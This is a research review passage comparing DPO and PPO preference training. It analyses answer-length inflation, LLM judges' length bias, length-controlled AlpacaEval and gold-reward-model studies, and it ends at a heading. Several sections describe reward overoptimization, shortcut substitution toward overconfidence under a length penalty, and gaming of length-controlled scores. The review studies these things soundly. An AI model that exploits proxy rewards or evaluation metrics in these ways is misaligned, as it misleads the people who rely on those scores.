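Later work confirmed that DPO lengthens answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the TL;DR and HH data. Rafailov, one of the paper's two lead authors, also helped develop DPO. The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, although the preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (averaging 37.9 versus 35.2 tokens on TL;DR, and 79.6 versus 75.7 on HH).

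A gap of 2.7 tokens may seem too small to matter, but the shared objective of DPO and PPO can magnify it. Suppose that the lengths of the reference model's answers, the preferred answers and the rejected answers all follow bell curves with the same spread, and that length is unrelated to anything else raters care about. The formula of Pan and colleagues for the best DPO model then gives

$$\text{average length}=\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\beta},$$

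where $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ are the average lengths of the reference model's, preferred and rejected answers. If the reference model averages 36.5 tokens on TL;DR, the average after training is about 42 tokens at $\beta=0.5$, 64 at $\beta=0.1$ and 90 at $\beta=0.05$. Park and colleagues likewise found that smaller values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

Given the spread in the TL;DR data, this corresponds to a very weak preference. A summary ten tokens longer than the one it is compared with would win about 54% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, that preference is enough to make the average summary about 75% longer.

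The 2023 TL;DR model used $\beta=0.5$, for which the formula predicts an increase of only about five tokens. This is another reason to doubt that its summaries were much longer than PPO's. The formula works less well for dialogue, where lengths are far from normally distributed. For HH, it predicts about 117 tokens at $\beta=0.1$, but *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li et al., 2024) measured 250 for a DPO model trained from the same Pythia base. The paper's DPO model for TL;DR averaged 54 tokens.

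#### A sum over tokens

Lu and colleagues think that the DPO loss itself adds to the problem. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the margin between a preferred answer of $T_w$ tokens and a rejected answer of $T_l$ tokens is

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t)},$$

where each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. If the preferred answer has 60 tokens and the rejected one 30, the margin at $\beta=0.1$ is $0.1\times(3-1.5)=0.15$. The model appears to have learned a preference, but the whole margin comes from the difference in length.

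This makes DPO sensitive to length without necessarily making it favor long answers. If the log-probability of every token had instead fallen by 0.05, the margin would be −0.15. This is realistic because both answers often become less likely during DPO training. A larger margin also reduces a pair's weight in the gradient, which counts against Lu and colleagues' claim that pairs with a longer preferred answer dominate training. However, a longer answer contributes more tokens to each update.

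Their experiment is stronger evidence than the argument. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each. The model's average over five benchmarks was 49.7 before this training, 51.0 after training on the first set, and 40.6 after training on the second. Training on the second set also lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0.

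Summing over every token in each answer seems to have caused most of the collapse. When Lu and colleagues changed the loss to sum over an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer, training on the same pairs gave an average of 49.7 and an IFEval score of 33.9. A preference for short answers, which a reward model could also have learned from such lopsided data, therefore probably explains only a smaller part of the collapse.

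#### An argument from gradients

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different explanation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial L/\partial \pi(y_w|x)}{\partial L/\partial \pi(y_l|x)}\right|=\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}.$$

Long answers have very low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. If the preferred answer is longer, its probability is usually far lower than the rejected answer's, and Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO then mostly raises the probability of the preferred answer. If the rejected answer is longer, DPO mostly makes that answer less likely, which does little to promote the shorter one.

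But the ratio depends on measuring changes in probability rather than log-probability. The loss contains only log-probabilities, and the two derivatives with respect to those are always equal in size. A long answer's tiny probability makes its derivative large, but it also makes any realistic change in that probability tiny, and the two effects cancel. The derivation alone therefore doesn't explain why answers get longer.

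Their measurements don't depend on this argument. They ran DPO from six starting models and recorded answer lengths on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. DPO's answers were longer in 11 of the 12 cases, by 8% to 41%. In the remaining case, a Qwen2 model on MT-Bench, they were 11% shorter.

#### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues also found little or no relation between length and DPO's implicit reward on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers sampled from the trained models. They take this as a sign that DPO exploits errors outside its training data, much as PPO can exploit a reward model.

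However, part of the relation is automatic. When a model scores its own samples, the average log ratio is the KL divergence, which can't be negative. Each extra token adds to it on average, so longer samples tend to get higher implicit rewards even if the model has learned nothing about length.

### PPO lengthens answers too

Lu and colleagues call this dependence on length a drawback unique to DPO, because a reward model gives a whole answer a single number. They are right that the summation over tokens is specific to DPO, but a reward model can still learn from the data that longer answers win, and PPO will then favor longer answers too. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, an ideal PPO run with the same $\beta$ would lengthen its answers by exactly as much as an ideal DPO run.

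Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found the same tendency with PPO in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). PPO made answers significantly longer than the SFT model's in every setting they tried, and reward rose with length. PPO also beat the SFT model according to a simulated judge, which raised the question of how much of the improvement was just extra text. Stiennon and colleagues had faced the same question with their PPO summarizers.

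Both methods can lengthen answers, but it isn't clear which does so more, because the studies used different base models, data and KL settings, all of which affect length. Even among the DPO runs, the effect ranged from no change to about a doubling. When Lu and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training, answer length went from 421 to 422 tokens. For Tülu 2 13B, it went from 262 to 372. Either method could therefore have had a length advantage in a particular experiment, and we can only tell which did from the measured lengths.

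### Do judges prefer length for its own sake?

GPT-4's scores rose with answer length in 2023. Park and colleagues cite a study of 13-billion-parameter models that found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate and the average number of unique tokens in its answers. But this correlation is across different models, and a better model may simply give answers with more content. A model also couldn't get a high count of unique tokens just by repeating itself.

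Deliberately changing an answer's length gives a cleaner test. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) took pairs with a known better answer and had a large model rewrite the worse one at about twice the length. Llama 3.1 8B then chose the worse answer 58.5% of the time, up from 24.9%, and Mistral 7B did so 65.7% of the time, up from 34.7%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%. The extra text was clearly responsible, but both models are small and much weaker judges than GPT-4.

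Results for stronger judges conflict. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured bias on pairs in which one answer had been padded, with positive scores for judges that favored the longer answer:

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Bias on padded pairs (*Judging the Judges*) |
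|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The two columns use different scales, but their results for Llama and Gemini still differ greatly. One likely reason is that MT-Bench answers differ in many ways besides length, which might largely hide a bias toward padding. Correlations so close to zero are still surprising, because longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should choose them somewhat more often. The padded pairs are the better test of whether a judge rewards length alone, and the results on those pairs vary by judge.

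Neither study included the March 2023 version of GPT-4 that Rafailov and colleagues used, so GPT-4o's neutral score isn't evidence that the original judge was neutral. Their comparison of GPT-4's judgments with people's suggests that it wasn't.

#### When longer answers are better

A judge can be right to prefer a longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that GPT-4 mostly rewards the additional information in a long answer. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they compared its normal answers with altered versions. Pasting the same answer three times or filling it with broad, unrelated details made it lose more often than it won. Asking GPT-4 for a detailed answer raised the win rate to 66%, and asking for a concise one cut it to 16%.

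People reacted much as GPT-4 did. They preferred the detailed answers to the normal ones 62% of the time and the concise answers only 11% of the time. GPT-4 judged the concise answers less harshly than people did.

Lu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 chose much shorter answers. Their DPO model for HH beat its SFT model 74% of the time with answers of 250 tokens. A version that combined DPO with further supervised training on the preferred answers averaged 41 tokens and won 86% of the time. SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages over tokens instead of summing, won 79% of the time with answers of 15 tokens, though Lu and colleagues thought many of its answers were too brief to be useful.

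When Park and colleagues tracked a DPO run on HH, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. They suggest that the model had quickly learned to exploit GPT-4's bias toward long answers. But length kept growing for the rest of the run while the win rate did not, so GPT-4 can't have been rewarding length without limit.

Some of the length preference in training data also seems worth learning. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the text in the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one. Reducing the weight partway worked better than ignoring that text entirely, probably because it contains some of what people liked about the answer.

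The results of Hu and colleagues may not apply to TL;DR, because summaries leave less room for useful detail than answers to open-ended questions do. In 2023, human raters chose PPO's TL;DR summaries less often than GPT-4 did. In dialogue, where people also like detail, replacing GPT-4 with human judges would not have removed the effect of length from the comparison.

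## What changes when length is controlled

The main ways to keep length from deciding a comparison are to compare only answers of similar length, penalize length during training, or use a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred at equal length. Ivison and colleagues scored their DPO and PPO models on a benchmark that uses the regression method, and PPO scored higher. The published figures for the 2023 TL;DR comparison are too sparse for any of these methods, but they allow a rough estimate of how much length could have mattered.

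### Comparing answers of similar length

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answer to each one and also judges whether a model's answer is better. The baseline answers average 364 words, so a model whose answers are much shorter is at a disadvantage if the judge is biased toward longer answers.

Hu and colleagues replaced the single baseline with five. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer every instruction in under 200 words, in 200 to 400 words, and so on up to 1,000, and then compared each model's answer with the baseline from the same band. They used this to check how much of DPO's benefit came from longer answers, by testing Tülu 2 models before and after DPO:

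| Model size | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain in win rate, usual baseline | Gain in win rate, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 and 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 193 and 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 184 and 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained, so most of DPO's improvement on this benchmark wasn't due to length.

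The true share may be even higher, because the bands are wide. The baselines average 146 words in the lowest band and 355 in the next. A 193-word answer from the 13B model before DPO would therefore usually be longer than the baseline it was compared with, while a 277-word answer after DPO would usually be shorter. If GPT-4 still favored the longer answer within a band, the comparison understated what DPO added.

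This test did not include a PPO model. One could compare DPO and PPO directly in the same way, using only prompts where their answers are about equally long, but those prompts might not be typical.

### Penalizing length in training

Park and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They subtracted a small amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token, which turns the objective that DPO and PPO share into

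$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. From here the derivation follows that of ordinary DPO. The best possible model is now

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta},$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|.$$

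In the difference between two rewards, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels as before. The length term stays, because the two answers can differ in length. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is therefore

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the length term adds 0.5 to the margin before any training if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. The margin has to reach 2.2 to fit the label with 90% confidence, so the two log ratios need to differ by only 17, instead of 22 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, they need to differ by 27. At the start of training, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The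 model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and more from pairs in which the shorter one was.

Under the bell-curve assumptions behind the earlier length formula, an $\alpha$ of about 0.0145 would cancel the TL;DR labelers' preference for longer summaries. Park and colleagues used 0.05 when they compared answer lengths, and the summaries were still slightly longer than the SFT model's. Either the assumptions are too crude or the labelers' preference isn't the only reason DPO's answers get longer. The second explanation would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that summing over tokens contributes to the increase.

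#### Results at equal length

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the length penalty made answers much shorter, while the win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR. Neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so the similar win rates suggest that the shorter answers had improved in other ways.

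The larger gains come from comparing runs with different $\beta$. Some runs with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty produced answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at $\beta=0.5$, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and close to 15% on TL;DR.

The penalty explains only part of these gains, because the better models had also moved further from the reference model. A high $\beta$ keeps answers short by limiting all changes from the reference model. A length penalty allows a lower $\beta$, so the model can learn more from the preferences without writing much longer answers.

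This matters for the 2023 comparison because Rafailov and colleagues trained their TL;DR model at $\beta=0.5$, where DPO may have had room to improve without producing longer summaries. The size of any improvement is uncertain because Park and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, which is smaller than GPT-J.

The penalty also prevented the early peak in win rate that ordinary DPO showed on HH. The run with the penalty kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

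All these comparisons are between DPO runs, so they don't show whether DPO or PPO is better at equal length. Subtracting $\alpha$ per token from PPO's reward would apply the same penalty to PPO. A fair comparison would apply the penalty to both methods or to neither.

### Adjusting the score by regression

Regression makes it possible to control for length without retraining a model or writing new baseline answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval 2. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

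$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference over all instructions, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from getting longer. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is, and the $\psi$ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

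To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\,\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big).$$

The length-controlled result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 60% against another model, that model scores 40% against it.

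Suppose a DPO model has $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.2$ and $\phi_{m,b}=0.6$, and ignore the instruction term. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.6\times 0.76=0.46$, and the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.26)$, or 56%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%. A PPO model that matches the baseline in both quality and length would score 50% in either case, so removing the length term changes DPO's six-point lead over PPO into a five-point deficit.

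Reversals like this happened on the real leaderboard. A DPO-trained Mistral model from the company Snorkel, scored on the best of 16 sampled answers, averaged 2,616 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. With length controlled, its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and it dropped eight places. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The largest drops in rank were among preference-trained open models, which would make sense if their developers had been choosing models by AlpacaEval score.

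#### Agreement with human rankings

Dubois and colleagues compared the adjusted scores with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is probably real, though a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07.

A correlation of 0.98 is very good for ranking a wide range of models but gives less assurance when comparing two similar ones. With 38 models, it corresponds to a typical ranking error of about two places, compared with nearly four at 0.94. DPO and PPO models trained from the same SFT model could easily be within two places of each other. Chatbot Arena voters may also like long answers for superficial reasons.

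Simpler corrections did almost as well. One averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate on those where its answer is shorter. This reached a correlation of 0.95, but if a model nearly always writes more than the baseline, the second win rate is based on very few instructions. Another correction, which divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length, reached 0.96.

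### DPO against PPO at equal length

In Ivison and colleagues' matched-data experiments, PPO scored an average of 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. They report using the length-controlled version of the benchmark, so any general tendency of PPO to write longer responses should not explain this lead. They don't give raw win rates, so we can't tell whether controlling for length increased PPO's lead, reduced it or changed which method was ahead.

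PPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't mean that it was better at following instructions in general. In Ivison and colleagues' averages, PPO led by only 0.1 points in the instruction-following category, which consists of AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. PPO also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, so for the category to be nearly even, it must have scored at least about three points lower than DPO on IFEval. IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer meets requirements such as a minimum word count, so a judge's taste doesn't affect it.

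Other results in the paper show that the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score can rise without a general improvement. When Ivison and colleagues weakened PPO's KL penalty, AlpacaEval 2 scores went up while accuracy on the math test GSM8K went down. Over three epochs of training, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but IFEval scores peaked after half an epoch and GSM8K scores after one. Replacing one 70-billion-parameter reward model with another raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.7 to 31.6, more than the gap between PPO and DPO, but lowered the average over all benchmarks by one point.

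Ivison and colleagues suggest that a weaker KL penalty helps on AlpacaEval 2 because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 was also the judge. Controlling for length doesn't remove this advantage. But the advantage can't fully explain the 3.4-point lead, since some of the five datasets had human labels and DPO used the same labels as PPO.

#### Could length explain the 2023 result?

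The regression needs individual verdicts and answer lengths, and Rafailov and colleagues reported neither for their TL;DR comparison. Their concise prompt was the closest they came to a length control. DPO did better with it than with the simple prompt, so a proper adjustment for length might have helped DPO.

DPO's win rate of 61% and PPO's of 57% differ by 0.165 in log-odds. If GPT-4 favored length as much as the TL;DR labelers did, at about 0.0145 log-odds per token, DPO's summaries would need to be about 11 tokens longer than PPO's to account for the whole gap. If GPT-4 favored length twice as much, they would need to be about six tokens longer.

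A difference of 11 tokens would be large for summaries of fewer than 40 tokens, and the few printed examples suggest that PPO's summaries were longer. Extra length therefore probably doesn't explain DPO's lead, and controlling for length might increase that lead.

Xu and colleagues' dialogue result in favor of PPO is also a count of GPT-4's verdicts, not adjusted for length. Without the lengths of the answers GPT-4 compared, we cannot tell which method an adjustment would favor.

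### When length control misleads

The regression greatly reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it entirely. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise as possible, to answer normally, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how this changed their win rates:

| Model | Raw: concise, normal, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
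| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4, 15.8, 23.2 | 21.6, 30.2, 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |

The adjusted score barely changed for Mixtral but varied by 12 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, more than three times PPO's lead over DPO on this benchmark. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out things that a reader needs. Even so, a gap of three or four points between two models whose answers typically differ in length is not strong evidence that one gives better answers.

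The adjustment can also be exploited. If someone cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves its good ones alone, the short answers lose and the regression attributes those losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which brought the adjusted rate down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

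#### When the extra length is useful

The same problem can arise without any cheating. The regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model, from whether the model wins more often on instructions where its answer is relatively long. Suppose a model writes more on subjects where its answers are more accurate. Its long answers will win more often because they are better, but the regression may attribute those wins to length and make the adjusted score too low.

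PPO's 3.4-point lead may be an underestimate. Ivison and colleagues found that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to reason step by step on math and reasoning problems. Writing out the steps makes an answer longer and often more accurate, and the regression may have treated part of that benefit as a length effect.

Hu and colleagues tested the length-controlled score against human judgments. They reused the comparisons of GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its normal ones, and added answers prompted to be detailed, relevant and logical. They also had people compare all three kinds with baselines of similar length. All figures are win rates in percent:

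| Type of answer | People, usual baseline | GPT-4 raw | GPT-4 length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled scores with the first column and find errors of 7 to 24 points, while the raw scores are off by at most about 5 points. They conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable.

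The length-controlled score estimates what the judge would prefer at equal length, so it should be compared with the last column, where people saw answers of similar length, rather than with the first. Compared with the last column, its errors are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The adjustment works better than Hu and colleagues suggest, but the adjusted score for the best set of answers is still roughly level with the baseline, even though people clearly preferred those answers.

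The raw human preference score is more relevant to someone choosing a chatbot, because users will see the long answers as they are. The adjusted score is better for finding out whether DPO or PPO teaches a model anything besides writing longer answers.

The adjusted score is also easy to misread as a penalty for long answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained two models with DPO on the same pairs of answers, which came from two small models. For one, they labelled the larger model's answer as preferred, and for the other they used GPT-4o's choices. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices did worse on AlpacaEval 2, and they think the length correction lowered its score because its answers were about 200 characters longer. But if the regression is accurate, it removes only what the judge added for length, so a lower adjusted score would mean that the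 answers were worse at equal length. The raw scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

#### Replacing one bias with another

Penalizing length in training carries a different risk, because a model that can no longer earn reward by writing more may learn another shortcut. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to PPO but without a value model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens.

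The penalty shortened the answers. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause these changes. Lamparth and colleagues repeated each setting with four random seeds.

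Park and colleagues used a penalty of the same form for DPO and judged the results by GPT-4's preferences. If GPT-4 rates confident answers more highly, their evaluation could have missed a similar shift. There is no direct evidence that one occurred, and the two studies used different training methods and penalty strengths.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removes a bias or shifts the model towards another, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The test has to include answers the model writes after training and measure other features as well as length. They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct these biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

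## What experiments with a known reward show

Nobody knows the true reward for summaries and dialogue, so a biased judge could always explain part of a gap between DPO and PPO. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the reward themselves. In the 2023 movie-review experiment, a sentiment classifier defined the reward, and DPO did better than PPO. Later studies used a large reward model in place of people. In those studies, training on fresh samples worked better than training on a fixed dataset, but a direct comparison of PPO with DPO gave mixed results.

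### The movie-review experiment

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb movie reviews. The model continued a review from its first two to eight tokens, and an existing classifier scored how positive the continuation was. The same classifier labeled the preference pairs, always marking the more positive continuation as preferred, so no labels were wrong. DPO trained on six pairs for each of 25,000 openings, or 150,000 pairs in total.

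The 22 training runs covered DPO, PPO with a learned reward model, two implementations of PPO with the true reward, and two simpler baselines. Rafailov and colleagues tested each model every 100 training steps and plotted its average reward against its KL divergence from the SFT model. DPO had the best reward-KL frontier and the highest reward overall.

It seems odd that DPO could beat PPO trained on the true reward, when DPO only saw which of two continuations scored higher. In fact a perfect PPO run could not have lost. Suppose a DPO model has a KL divergence of $k$, and choose $\beta$ so that the best possible model for the true reward, $\pi^*$, has the same divergence. No model has a higher penalized reward than $\pi^*$, so

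$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}(r)-\beta k\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(r)-\beta k.$$

If $\pi^*$, the optimum of PPO's objective, and the DPO model have the same divergence from the reference model, their penalties cancel, and $\pi^*$ earns at least as much reward. This is true regardless of what DPO learned or what value of $\beta$ it used. If DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence, then PPO had not found its optimum.

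PPO's KL targets were probably high enough to allow a perfect score. Suppose the reward is 1 for a positive continuation and 0 for a negative one, and the SFT model writes positive ones half the time. The perfect score with the lowest KL divergence comes from dropping the negative continuations and keeping the relative probabilities of the others. Each remaining continuation becomes twice as likely, so the KL divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If only one continuation in ten was positive, it would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3. PPO's KL targets ranged from 3 to 12. On these assumptions, much of the divergence in a PPO run that fell short of a perfect score came from changes unrelated to sentiment.

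Noise can cause this kind of waste. If a sampled continuation praises a film and happens to mention the soundtrack, a high reward makes both the praise and mentions of the soundtrack more likely. The push towards soundtracks averages out over many samples, but each batch leaves some random drift, which raises the KL divergence without raising the reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts PPO's noisy estimates from single samples with DPO's loss, which depends on a relation between two samples and needs no such estimates. DPO is also subject to some of this noise, though less, because the two continuations in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to sentiment.

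Poor settings or an implementation fault could also have made PPO perform worse, even though Rafailov and colleagues tuned it. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimize with the tools of 2023, but it isn't evidence that the model DPO optimizes toward is better.

The conditions also suited DPO unusually well because the preference pairs were plentiful, came from the model being trained, and had noise-free labels. Human preference data rarely have any of these properties.

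### Putting a reward model in the place of people

Sentiment is a simple thing to reward. To study something closer to human preference, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a design that several later comparisons adopted:

1. Choose a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold reward model. Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons.
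2. Have the SFT model write two answers to each prompt, and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and held back 10% for testing.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. Train the language model against the proxy, without access to the gold scores. A DPO run skips the proxy and trains on the labeled pairs.
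5. Score the finished model's answers with the gold reward model.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, so the proxy should have the same difficulty capturing the gold model.

This design removes several of the confounds in the 2023 comparisons. The labels and the final scores come from the same source, so the judge and the labelers can't have different preferences. Raters also don't disagree. Scoring takes little enough compute that experimenters can test every checkpoint on thousands of prompts, and they can measure exactly how far the proxy differs from the known reward. However, the design doesn't correct for unequal tuning or ensure that both methods learn from equally suitable answers.

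#### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues used the design to study overoptimization, in which a model keeps improving according to the proxy while its true reward falls. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For PPO, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d=a/b-1$, where the gold score equals $b\,d$. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is about 20, and by a divergence of 100 it has fallen to 0.40. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint of that run would miss more than half of what PPO had achieved. Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

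For best-of-N, the curve had the form $d\,(a-b\,d)$, and both the rise and the fall came at much lower KL divergences. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. A model can diverge a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, or change its behavior a lot through a small, targeted divergence. This caveat applies to every reward-KL frontier that compares PPO with DPO, including the one for movie reviews. If the only aim is good answers, the method that reaches a higher true reward is better, even if it diverges more.

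With the gold score plotted against the proxy score instead, PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher gold peak. The 2023 dialogue experiment used best-of-128 in place of a working PPO model. If PPO also peaks higher in dialogue, best-of-128 was easier to beat than a good PPO run would have been.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the explicit KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given divergence, and its effect was like stopping the run early. They mostly used default PPO settings, however, and suspected that this result was especially sensitive to those settings. The finding fits the dialogue result of Xu and colleagues, whose PPO did nearly as well without the penalty as with it.

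### Does it matter where the answers come from?

Tang and colleagues adapted the gold design to compare online with offline training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on human labels and used it to relabel four datasets: the TL;DR summaries, the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's HH data, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. The language models and the proxy had 770 million parameters each. (Their gold and proxy models compare two answers directly and don't give each one a separate score.)

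Both kinds of training used the same loss, called IPO. Let $\Delta$ be the log ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The IPO loss is

$$\left(\beta\Delta-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

so at $\beta=0.1$ the model aims for $\Delta=5$. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. In offline training, the model learned from the relabeled pairs. In online training, it sampled its own pairs and the proxy labeled them. The gold model then compared the results with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

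Online training generally did better at equal KL divergence, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The higher peaks matter because they don't depend on KL divergence being a fair budget. The lead was largest on TL;DR and helpfulness.

Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain this. Tang and colleagues ran online training with one fixed group of settings, while for offline training they varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of steps and pooled all the results. The fixed online settings came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on TL;DR, but they did no such tuning for the other three datasets.

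#### Testing the explanations

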